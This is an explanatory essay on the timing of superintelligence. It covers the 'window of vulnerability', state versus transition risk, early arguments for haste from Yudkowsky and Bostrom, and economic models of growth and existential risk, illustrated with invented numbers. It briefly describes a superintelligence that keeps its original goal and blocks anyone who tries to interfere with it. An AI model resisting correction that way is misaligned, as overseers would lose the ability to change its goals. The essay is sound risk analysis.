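# Should advanced AI be hastened or delayed? The window of vulnerability between technological and intellectual progress

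## The gap between what humanity can build and what it can handle

The dispute over the timing of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether humanity would fare better if the most capable AI systems arrived soon or late. It is part of the study of existential catastrophes, which would kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The dispute covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do about the full range of human intellectual work, but mainly concerns superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. Many writers on both sides agree that building a superintelligence would be dangerous but disagree about how that danger compares with the danger of going on without one.

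Going on without advanced AI can be dangerous because technological and intellectual progress move at different speeds. Technological progress expands what people can build. Intellectual progress here means improvement in the ability to understand and decide well, whether through better brains, better institutions or machine help. A weapon can go from theory to test within a few years, but nobody knows how to make a government wiser that quickly. The window of vulnerability is the period in which humanity has technology that could destroy it but lacks the intelligence, wisdom or institutions to handle that technology safely.

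### What opens the window, and what could close it

Humanity has always lived with threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Wild Cards* suggests that the greatest risks may now come from humanity's own progress, and gives nuclear weapons and engineered organisms as examples. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom adds molecular nanotechnology (building materials and machines molecule by molecule), climate engineering, and tools of social control that could make a tyranny permanent.

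The window of vulnerability concerns existential risks, which Bostrom (2002) distinguished from "endurable" ones in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. People disagree about whether today's nuclear arsenals could cause a disaster humanity could not recover from, so there is no agreement on when the window opens.

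The window of vulnerability might close if people became more intelligent, for instance through genetic selection, or if institutions improved until states could reliably avoid wars and arms races. A superintelligence might also do much to close it. Bostrom expects that such a system would make fewer mistakes than humans, would recognise sooner when a technology needs precautions, and could in some scenarios end the rivalries that drive people to take risks. These benefits depend on successful alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. An unaligned superintelligence could itself kill everyone while the window is still open.

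*State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* describes history as a path that eventually settles into one of two stable conditions, existential catastrophe or existential safety. In the safe condition, society has enough wisdom and coordination to guarantee its future, perhaps with the help of a friendly AI. The window of vulnerability closes in either case, and the debate is over which route makes safety most likely.

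### A phrase from the missile age

The expression "window of vulnerability" comes from the nuclear arms race. In the 1970s American hawks feared that Soviet intercontinental missiles would become accurate enough, to within about 1,000 feet, to destroy American missiles in their hardened silos. *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* (Frank von Hippel, 2024) recounts how the Committee on the Present Danger, which leading hawks founded in 1976, rejected the intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet accuracy and pressed for a rival assessment by its own experts. That assessment, by a group known as Team B, leaned towards the worst case and pushed later official estimates in the same direction. The strategist Paul Nitze published charts that predicted immense Soviet superiority within a decade. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, he proposed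 building many cheap shelters from which the missiles could launch.

The archive of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet nuclear expert, later showed that Soviet missiles still lacked the necessary accuracy in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had adopted a posture of launching its silo-based missiles during an attack, before incoming warheads could reach them. This was meant to be an interim measure but is still in force, and von Hippel considers the danger of accidental launch its major disadvantage. The episode is a reason to be careful with arguments of this form, since the window turned out to be largely imaginary and the remedy created a danger of its own. It is not evidence about engineered pathogens.

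It is unclear who first applied the phrase "window of vulnerability" to technology in general rather than missiles, but the idea is older than its present name. In 1978 the astronomer Carl Sagan discussed the speculation that no technical civilization has visited us because such civilizations destroy themselves before advancing much further. He called such despair premature. (The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) quotes the passage at the start of his notes on existential risk.) Bostrom wrote in 2002 that accelerating technology might be bringing humankind to "a critical phase in its career". Economists who model growth and existential risk use "time of perils" for much the same period.

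Bostrom came closest to the present sense in a 2019 paper on what he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that at some level of technology civilization almost certainly suffers devastation unless it becomes far better at policing and coordinating itself. In a passage that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes, he supposes that someone discovers an easy way to produce nuclear explosions. The discovery begins a "period of vulnerability", which ends when technology has advanced enough to make the danger manageable. Bostrom's paper also compares invention to drawing balls at random from an urn, some of them deadly. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that this picture is unrealistic, because if the draws are independent, no invention can make a later one safer. The objection matters for the timing of AI because the case for haste depends on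 an invention that protects against later ones.

### Risk by the year and risk by the step

A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. It includes that condition because humanity will face the dangers of 2090 only if it survives until then. With a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.998 in any one year and 0.998^100, or about 82%, over a century. The chance of catastrophe during the century is therefore about 18%, slightly less than the 20% that simple addition would give.

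Cumulative risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in a given period. It can fall even if the hazard rate rises for a while. Ten years at 0.4% a year carry a total risk of about 4%, so a society that doubled its hazard for a decade, and thereby eliminated it, would face much less risk than one that stayed at 0.2% for a century. At a constant 0.2% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 350 years and keeps rising towards certainty. Anyone who wants humanity to last must therefore want the hazard to fall towards zero eventually, but people disagree about how to achieve this.

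In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as a condition lasts, from step risks, which arise once, from passing through a change, and disappear when the change is complete. A soldier who keeps his head above the parapet faces a state risk, because the longer he stays there, the likelier a sniper is to hit him. Asteroid impacts are also a state risk, and Bostrom says the same of the danger of nuclear war in a world without any authority above its states. His example of a step risk, which many later writers call a transition risk, is crossing a minefield, where running does not halve the danger. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the distinction to his book but notes that a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead mentions it earlier.

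Bostrom classes the creation of superintelligence as a transition risk if the takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is fast. The danger would then depend on what preparations people had made, and hardly at all on whether the takeoff lasted twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. If the takeoff lasted decades, with powerful and half-understood systems in use throughout, the danger would be much more like a state risk, and a longer takeoff would add to it.

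The EA Forum entry is too quick to infer that most existential risk comes from transitions. Its argument is that man-made risks far outweigh natural ones and tend to be transition risks, but nuclear war, Bostrom's own example, is a man-made risk that accumulates every year. We have to assess each technology separately to see how much man-made risk builds up over time, like nuclear war, and how much comes from the transition itself, like crossing a minefield. The harm from waiting depends in large part on the answer.

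### Whose survival counts

Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about the timing of advanced AI, because they count different people's interests. In this debate, a person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom's 2014 definition also includes people who will come to exist whichever way the decision goes. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, and treats a happy life in a thousand years as worth no less than one today.

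The choice between these views changes which risks belong in the hazard rate. The impersonal view is mainly concerned with whether humanity survives, while the person-affecting view also counts ordinary deaths, since a person who dies of heart disease the year before superintelligence arrives misses whatever it might have done for her. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the average person alive to have about 40 years left. That corresponds to a constant hazard of 2.5% a year, more than twelve times the 0.2% above. At that rate, almost everyone now alive would miss the benefits if superintelligence were delayed by a century. On the impersonal view, the same delay might do little harm. Bostrom (2003) found that even very long delays can in theory be right if they lower existential risk.

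The person-affecting view favours speed only under some conditions. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, points out that once specific technologies offer even a modest chance of greatly extending life, living people have long futures to lose and should become wary of catastrophe again. Using the view in an analysis also does not commit anyone to it. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered.

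### An example with invented numbers

The figures that follow are pure invention. They estimate nothing, and serve only to show the structure of the dispute.

Suppose that humanity faces a hazard of 0.2% a year, waits 100 years, and then builds a superintelligence, with a 10% chance that the transition ends in catastrophe. Suppose too that a successful transition removes all further danger. The chance of coming through both the wait and the transition is the product of the two chances of survival:

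0.998<sup>100</sup> × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.819 × 0.90 ≈ 0.74

or about 74%. Now let humanity wait only 50 years. The chance of surviving the wait goes up to about 90.5%, and if the transition is still only 10% risky, overall survival rises to about 81%. But half a century of safety work (research and engineering that lowers the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe) has now gone missing, so the transition may well be riskier. Halving the wait leaves humanity better off only as long as the transition risk r satisfies

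0.905 × (1 − r) > 0.737

which means r below about 18.6%. At 15% haste still wins, with 77% survival. At 25% it loses, with 68%. The sum can run the other way as well: a wait of 150 years would have to bring the transition risk down from 10% to about half a percent merely to break even with 100.

The threshold is very sensitive to the hazard, as the same calculation shows with two other rates.

| Hazard while waiting | Survival: 100-year wait, then a 10% transition risk | Transition risk at which a 50-year wait does equally well |
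|---|---|---|
| 0.02% a year | 88% | 10.9% |
| 0.2% a year | 74% | 18.6% |
| 1% a year | 33% | 45.5% |

At the level of risk in the top row, haste is a mistake if losing fifty years of preparation adds even one percentage point to the transition risk. At the level in the bottom row, haste would still be the better choice even if that loss made the transition four times as dangerous.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that delaying advanced AI tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it if AI risk is relatively low. This is a sensible first approximation, but the effect of delay also depends on how quickly AI risk falls in the meantime. If the transition to advanced AI carried a 50% risk that no amount of work could reduce, waiting would only add each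 year's risk from other sources, so an earlier transition would be better, supposing that humanity had to make it at all. Delay lowers total risk when each year of waiting reduces the transition risk by more than it adds in other risks.

The example also assumes that the hazard stays constant, although new weapons could raise it and wiser people or better institutions could lower it. It assumes that the people who take the final step would be no more capable after a century than before, and that somebody can choose the date.

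Those who want to hasten AI think the risk humanity faces each year is high or rising, and that superintelligence is the best way to end it. Another argument for haste, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), is that humanity will have to deal with greater-than-human intelligence eventually, and will face one risk instead of two if it does so before nanotechnology arrives. Those who want to delay AI think the transition is the largest risk humanity faces, and that time spent on safety work, or on making people and institutions more capable, improves the chance of survival by more than waiting reduces it. Others want to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and slowing dangerous ones, a policy called differential technological development. They would delay any pause until AI is close to the critical step, when its makers can study the systems they fear.

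## The case for haste: superintelligence before other dangerous technologies

In 1995 *Wired* quoted the engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, as expecting it in 2015. Some people who took such dates seriously also expected the technology to kill them. Yudkowsky (1999), then about twenty years old, concluded in *The Plan to Singularity* that humanity had to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived, and drew up a programme for doing so.

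The "Singularity" of the title is the use of technology to create an intelligence greater than human. Yudkowsky's goal was at least one such mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. He planned to reach it through a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence gained from each redesign to make the next. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These dates were his estimate of the deadline, not of when it would most likely be finished, and he warned that nobody could count on having until 2020. He first planned to create an entire industry around open-source AI, modeled on the early Web. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he came to think that a small private team might be able to build the seed AI alone.

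### How the dates carry the argument

Yudkowsky dated each technology by "Current Rate No Singularity", the year it would arrive if work continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies sped it up. He acknowledged that these dates were guesses.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010, perhaps earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
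| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that join a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a particular brain into a computer) | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

Everything in the table that might produce better minds comes after nanotechnology, which he expected to destroy the existing ones. Waiting for enhanced children would mean living through twenty years of nanotechnology first, and waiting for uploading would mean thirty.

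AI was also ten years late, but Yudkowsky thought money and effort could close the gap. AI was software, and in January 2000 he remarked that it could run on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer, whereas uploading needed advanced nanotechnology that would come after nanotechnological weapons. In 1998 he had also written that he could not rely on the world surviving long enough to see enhanced humans, and that they would build AI anyway, since designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one.

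In the table, the re-engineered adults are due five years before AI, so Yudkowsky's choice of AI depended less on the dates than on his judgement that AI would benefit more from investment than brain research would.

He was much less specific about how the world would end. He imagined powerful organisations racing to develop military nanotechnology and then using it for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside those organisations tried to seize control. He admitted he could not work out what stages the technology would go through or how governments would react. He thought nanotechnological weapons had none of the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely.

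In March 1999 Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". The danger he named was extinction through nanotechnological war, which he expected before 2015 and thought could come as early as 2003. He considered 2020 a realistic date for a self-improving AI, though on the most optimistic assumptions his own project might succeed in 2006.

A correspondent who signed himself den Otter objected that superintelligence was the greater danger. He saw nanotechnology as fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a superintelligence would have everyone at its mercy. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence might turn out to be benevolent, while a swarm of self-copying machines would certainly not decide to spare anyone. He concluded that people would do best to build AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative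 probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence". This is a good reply if the swarm is certain to come, and Yudkowsky thought it nearly was. If the swarm is unlikely, hurrying trades a good chance of survival for an unknown one.

### Bostrom's argument from order

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, similarly concluded, without giving dates, that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". If superintelligence is feasible, he reasoned, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will probably have to face its risks whatever it does now. A superintelligence could help to reduce other existential risks, including the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it without that help and then face the risks of superintelligence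 as well.

*Existential Risks*, his paper of the year before, argues that a superintelligence could help by advising on policy. It would also speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. But nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception the paper allows is that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so people who think the first superintelligence should begin as a human mind have a reason to want nanotechnology first.

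A little algebra brings out why the argument is attractive. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, *n* the chance that nanotechnology does so if humanity faces it alone, and *m* the smaller chance that it does so when a superintelligence is there to help. The chances of surviving both technologies are:

- superintelligence first: (1 − s) × (1 − m)
- nanotechnology first: (1 − n) × (1 − s)

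The factor (1 − s) appears in both lines, so superintelligence first is the better order whenever m is smaller than n, whether s is 5% or 95%. Two people who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is could still agree that it should come first. But this holds only if s has the same value in both lines, which requires superintelligence to be no more dangerous when it comes early than when it comes late.

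### Caution and the end of progress

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both feared that humanity would acquire too much power too soon. *Why safety is not safe* raises the opposite concern, that humanity will stop gaining power. A contributor called rwallace published it in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning. It opens in the year 3009 with a librarian travelling by horse and cart, who has read of an age when people flew to the moon. He never finds out what went wrong, because no war or plague caused the decline. Progress stopped, and much later humanity died out without ever having settled beyond Earth.

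The historical model for the story is China. In the fifteenth century, Chinese fleets under Admiral Zheng He reached East Africa in ships arguably better than anything Europe could build, and by the sixteenth century the fleets were gone. Europe carried on where China had stopped, but rwallace argues that in a globalised world there may soon be no outside society to do the same. The present may then be a window of opportunity that closes for good, and people overlook this because violent dangers are more vivid to them than slow decline.

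China is weak evidence that caution closes such windows. The immediate cause was political, and rwallace says nobody yet understands the deeper causes, so the example cannot show that worry about dangerous inventions played any part. The essay is also about technology in general, and above all about settling space, so it supports hurrying AI only to the extent that AI would advance other technologies.

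Much of the discussion in the replies was about whether a fallen civilization could recover. Some readers thought not, because modern mining has used up the ores that people with medieval tools could reach; others pointed out that ruined cities would be an excellent source of metal. One reader identified the real disagreement as how likely permanent stagnation is compared with a catastrophe from new technology. Another asked whether rwallace would have sided with Enrico Fermi, who wanted to publish a measurement showing that purified graphite was useful for nuclear work, or with Leo Szilard, who wanted to keep it secret. German scientists working on a bomb, unaware that they could use purified graphite, depended on a supply of deuterium that the Allies were able to destroy. Physics continued even though that result was withheld, and slowing the approach to superintelligence need not stop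 technological progress either. The slowdown would resemble the librarian's world only if it lasted a very long time or spread to a great many other fields.

### The premises and their weak points

The case for building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies can be put in five premises.

1. A technology that could destroy humanity is on its way, and people will probably misuse it.
2. People and institutions will not become wise enough to handle it in time.
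3. With enough effort, superintelligence can arrive first.
4. Superintelligence would greatly reduce the danger from the other technology, while the other technology would do little to make superintelligence safer.
5. Humanity will have to face the danger of superintelligence eventually, and facing it early makes it no worse.

If all five are true, humanity should build superintelligence as soon as it can. The possibility of stagnation is a further reason to hurry, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

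Yudkowsky's prediction about nanotechnology failed badly. He gave a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, but no machines of the kind he feared exist today. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, counts this among the clearest examples of Yudkowsky's overconfidence about new technologies. Garfinkel concedes that he deliberately picked poor predictions and that it might be unfair to bring up one Yudkowsky made at about twenty. He still finds it informative, partly because he doesn't consider twenty all that young. AI has come much further than nanotechnology, and according to Garfinkel the Singularity Institute's early technical work has been of little clear use to it.

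The plan might have done more harm if it had succeeded. The Institute thought its AI would probably pass the human level around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky later disavowed his early work and became a leading voice for delay. He has since written that his plans did not account for how difficult and important alignment is. An AI built to those plans would have exposed everyone to a real danger to prevent one that did not arrive. The American hawks of the 1970s made a similar mistake when they relied on worst-case estimates of Soviet missile accuracy.

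*The Plan to Singularity* describes a method of choosing between actions by how much each one shifts the probabilities of good and bad futures. Yudkowsky advised against using it when the answer is "sensitive to minor fluctuations in the model of reality", which might have warned him about his own case for haste. His range for nanotechnology extended to 2020, which was also his date for AI, so within his own range of uncertainty the two might have arrived together even without accelerating AI.

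**Dangers other than nanotechnology.** The forecast about nanotechnology failed, but the general argument could still hold for another dangerous technology. It fits nuclear weapons poorly because they have existed since 1945. Superintelligence cannot arrive before them, so hastening it could only reduce the number of years humanity is exposed to them. The benefit depends on the chance of nuclear war in each of those years and on whether humanity could recover from one. Yudkowsky did not think nuclear war was likely.

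Engineered pathogens fit the argument much better. In October 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology and AI would keep getting easier until a single person could build them, and the same worry applies to biology. One reader who replied to *Why safety is not safe* already expected biological weapons to come within the reach of individuals. But the ability to make pathogens spreads gradually, so there is no single date before which superintelligence would have to arrive. Getting superintelligence a year sooner removes one year's risk, so the argument justifies only as much haste as avoiding that risk is worth. The risk can also be reduced without superintelligence, and *Existential Risks* lists vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors among the things to speed up. These would make it less dangerous to face pathogens without a superintelligence, and so reduce the benefit of its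 help.

Bostrom described how people might survive even nanotechnology without a superintelligence. He imagined a laboratory that develops a general-purpose molecular assembler at a time when dangerous self-copying machines are much easier to make than defences against them. States would then have to restrict the use of assemblers and monitor one another until the defences were ready, and use force against any country that refused. The proposal is grim and could fail in many ways, and he doubted that any ban could be completely effective, but it means that destruction is not certain without a superintelligence. The argument for haste requires only that a superintelligence would handle such dangers much better than people would.

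Building superintelligence first would not prevent the development of nanotechnology, and may bring it sooner. Bostrom's 2003 paper says that a superintelligence would probably develop every technology that people can now foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing and advanced weaponry, but its conclusion does not address this complication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, also lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the challenges that rapid growth in machine intelligence would bring.

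Bostrom's answer is implicit in his description of the first superintelligence, which he thought would quite possibly have no rival and be able to block any attempt to interfere with its goals. If those goals are good, it can develop the weapons and the defences together and prevent anyone from misusing the weapons. But if several governments or companies have AI systems of similar strength, each could use its own to design new weapons, and the years of rivalry that Yudkowsky feared from nanotechnology would begin with AI. Systems well short of superintelligence might also help someone make a pathogen before any system can protect people from it. In the algebra above, these possibilities raise m, and if m rises above n, the argument supports the opposite order.

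In 1999, Yudkowsky thought that an early superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a later one. He told a correspondent that if benevolent superintelligences are possible at all, it will be because nothing stands in their way, and not because people "mounted a heroic effort". If he was right, people can do little to improve the odds, and waiting would not help. In the same message he gave a probability between 10% and 60%, but did not make clear whether he meant the chance that humanity survives or the chance that it does not. On either reading, he thought the chance of disaster might exceed one half, and he still recommended haste.

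In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) recalled once being sure that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but no longer claimed to know that humans would see its ethics as kindness.

Bostrom saw value in preparing for superintelligence. In his 2003 paper, the designers choose the system's original goal, and he thought humanity's entire future might depend on their choice. A superintelligence that starts with a friendly goal will keep it, because changing it would make the original goal harder to achieve. For the same reason, one that starts with the goal of making paperclips will keep making them. The designers therefore have to get the goal right before launch, which takes time. Proceeding "with great care" thus conflicts with proceeding "as soon as possible", and Bostrom does not say how many years of delay a given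 amount of care is worth.

The algebra can say how much extra danger haste can afford. Suppose, to make the case as favourable to haste as possible, that a superintelligence would remove the danger from the other technology completely, so that m is zero. Let s<sub>early</sub> and s<sub>late</sub> be the risk from superintelligence when it comes first and when it comes second. Superintelligence first is then the better order as long as

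s<sub>early</sub> < 1 − (1 − n) × (1 − s<sub>late</sub>)

This example uses an invented figure of 30% for the risk from superintelligence if it arrives late. If the other technology has a 70% chance of destroying humanity, as Yudkowsky believed of nanotechnology, haste is the better choice even if it raises the risk from superintelligence to 78%. If the other technology has a 5% chance, haste is a mistake once it raises the risk from superintelligence above 33.5%. Yudkowsky's estimate of 70% therefore allowed him to be nearly indifferent to the quality of the AI, but anyone who puts the other danger at a few per cent has to care about it.

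If AI is the most dangerous technology on the list, the order of arrival matters less than the quality of the work on AI. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 90% risk whether it comes first or second, and that the other technology carries a 5% risk. Building superintelligence first gives a 10% chance of survival, and building it second gives 9.5%, a difference of half a percentage point. But if the extra time reduced the risk from superintelligence from 90% to 89%, building it second would give about a 10.5% chance of survival, and waiting would be the better choice.

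Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could make other dangerous technologies safer. If superintelligence is itself the dangerous technology, the same reasoning favours hastening whatever would help people build it well. One candidate is the enhancement of human intelligence, which *Existential Risks* recommends pursuing as vigorously as possible. Yudkowsky had ruled out enhancement as too slow because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world before enhanced children could begin contributing in 2030. That objection is much weaker now, because the nanotechnology has not arrived.

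## The case for haste: models in which faster progress lowers total risk

Yudkowsky and Bostrom compared two dangerous technologies and asked which should come first. Economists have asked more broadly whether humanity is more likely to survive if technology as a whole advances faster. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) concluded that it often is, and he and the economist Philip Trammell have since rebuilt its model. Their models measure only whether civilization survives, while Bostrom's 2026 timing model also counts the ordinary deaths of people now alive.

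### The first model

Aschenbrenner divided the economy into two sectors. One produces goods for people to consume. The other produces safety, which covers anything from pollution control to non-proliferation treaties and better containment in laboratories. The hazard rate depends on the total output of both:

δ = δ̄ × C<sup>ε</sup> × H<sup>−β</sup>

Here C is consumption, H is safety, and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β how strongly safety lowers it. If a society always assigns the same fraction of its workers and scientists to safety, the consumption and safety sectors grow together, and whether the hazard rises or falls depends on which exponent is larger. If ε is 1.2 and β is 1, each doubling of the economy raises the hazard by about 15%, without limit, whereas if the values are swapped, the hazard shrinks towards zero as the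 economy grows.

Aschenbrenner then let the society choose how much to spend on safety. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they move workers and scientists into the safety sector. If ε is only moderately larger than β, the hazard rises for a time and then falls, and faster growth brings the fall sooner. If ε is much larger and research quickly becomes less productive, no allocation can prevent an eventual catastrophe. Aschenbrenner (2020), a revised version, makes the same case for growth, and his *The Risks of Stagnation*, published in For Our Posterity, argues that a society that stops growing stays at its present level of danger.

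According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considered this the best argument that the present danger is temporary. But he objected that in the model the danger comes from consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Eating out more often does not make pathogens easier to engineer, and a society whose consumption stopped growing could still invent something lethal.

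Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), again in *Existential Risk and Growth*, made the hazard depend directly on technology, and they believe the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. They also dropped the two sectors and split the argument into two parts, the first of which involves no economics.

### Fewer years at each level of danger

Let A stand for the overall level of technology, including both the ability to engineer a pathogen and the ability to detect one. Suppose that the hazard rate depends on A and on nothing else. The chance that humanity survives is then

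S = exp(−∫ δ(A) dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over all future years, and may be called the cumulative hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rewrite it as a sum over levels of technology instead of years. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, humanity spends a time of dA/Ȧ at each small step dA, so

∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA

The cumulative hazard is therefore the sum of each technology level's hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends at that level. Moving through the levels twice as fast halves the time spent at each, which halves the cumulative hazard.

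Suppose, using invented numbers, that technology has four more stages before the danger ends, and that each takes 25 years at today's speed. The hazard is 0.2% a year in the first stage, 0.8% in the second and third, and 0.2% in the fourth. That averages 0.5% a year for 100 years, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.5 and a 61% chance of survival. At double speed the stages take 50 years, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.25, and the chance of survival rises to 78%.

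| Years from now | Chance of having survived, today's speed | Chance of having survived, double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95% | 88% |
| 50 | 78% | 78% |
| 100 | 61% | 78% |

The faster society is in more danger for the first 50 years because it enters the worst stages sooner. In year 20 its members face four times the hazard they would have faced at the slower speed, and many of them would conclude that the acceleration was a mistake. The faster society benefits only later, once it is out of danger while the slower one is still at risk. In slides for a January 2025 talk on *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology. This reverses the usual view that those who care most about the distant future should be the most cautious.

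The result also requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. If it never does, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration, though the acceleration may make it happen sooner.

Permanent stagnation is fatal in this model, even if further progress would have lowered the hazard, because stagnation keeps the hazard constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then than it is today, but humanity would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

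### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The argument so far gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, and critics doubt that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason. A Kuznets curve describes a quantity that first rises and then falls as a country grows richer. Simon Kuznets proposed one for inequality, and later economists found conditions under which pollution would follow one too. A country tolerates smoke for the sake of factories while it is poor, then pays to clean the air once it is rich. *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner's popular account in Works in Progress, applies the idea to humanity's survival.

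In the 2024 model, A is also the most that society could consume. It actually consumes a fraction x of that, and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for services such as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky methods of production. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

Both exponents are positive, so technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is larger than α, so a society could always make itself safer by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. Without that assumption, a society could survive only if its consumption collapsed.

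A planner chooses x each year, weighing present consumption against the future. While the society is poor, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner gives up none, and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts giving up consumption and the hazard begins to fall. This does not require any special concern for distant generations. Expected growth also helps before it arrives, because people who expect a richer future have more to lose and will give up more consumption to protect it.

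Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is exactly 1, a 1% rise in consumption benefits a rich person as much as a poor one. If γ is above 1, it benefits the rich person less, so sacrificing a given percentage of consumption hurts less as society grows richer, while losing the future remains just as bad. The planner then gives up an ever larger share, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely, whereas catastrophe is certain if γ is 1 or less.

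Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics, which meets the model's condition that γ be above 1. But economists base such estimates on how people behave at today's incomes. The model requires γ to stay above 1 in societies hundreds of times richer, and nobody has any evidence about those.

They illustrate the curve with a simulation that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, following Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, and choose the other values so that the hazard peaks about 25 years from now. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from today onward is roughly 65%.

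Most of the danger in this simulation comes after the peak. By the paper's formula, the hazard climbs for 25 years to about 0.18% a year, and the total risk over those years is only about 3.5%. The rest of the 35% builds up during the decline, which is very slow. In the long run the hazard falls by about 0.4% of its value each year, so it takes some 170 years to halve. Humanity can therefore remain in danger for centuries after risk passes the peak of a Kuznets curve.

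Using the same simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the leap removes only ten years of exposure to a hazard of a little over 0.1% a year. If today's hazard were 1% a year, the proportional increase in the chance of survival would be roughly ten times as large.

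In this model, slowing down can be dangerous even if progress never stops. If technology keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls quickly enough, society does not become rich enough in time to bring the cumulative hazard under control. With the simulation's values, catastrophe is certain if technology grows only in proportion to the fifth power of time. Such growth would be rapid at first, but its yearly rate would fall to 1% after 500 years and keep falling.

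### Danger from the experiments themselves

Everything above treats the danger as a state risk, but some of it may come from developing something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides give work in a frontier virology laboratory and "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as examples of such transition risks.

The economist Charles Jones has compared this sort of risk to Russian roulette, where, as in Bostrom's minefield, hurrying does not change the danger. Suppose every new technology requires one experiment with a fixed chance of catastrophe. Doubling the speed of progress doubles the number of experiments each year but halves the number of years needed to develop the same technologies, so the total risk stays the same.

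Speed does add risk if the hazard grows faster than the rate of experiments. That could happen if researchers had no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, or if inspectors could not keep up. If the hazard is proportional to v<sup>ζ</sup>, where v is the speed of progress, then the risk over a given distance is proportional to v<sup>ζ−1</sup>, because covering that distance takes a time proportional to 1/v. Speed therefore makes no difference when ζ is 1, while doubling the speed doubles the risk when ζ is 2.

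If all the danger comes from experiments, a permanent halt is the safest course, because humanity never performs the more advanced ones. A society that merely slows down will still perform them all eventually. When ζ is 1, it gains nothing from the delay unless it uses the extra time to make the experiments safer. The Russian roulette comparison leaves out that possibility.

In reality humanity probably faces both sorts of risk at once. The following illustration, again with invented numbers, shows how they pull in opposite directions. Let the hazard per year be

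a + kv²

where v is 1 at today's speed. The term a is the danger of existing technology, and kv² is the danger from experiments. It takes 1/v years to make as much progress as humanity now makes in one year, so the risk per unit of progress is

a/v + kv

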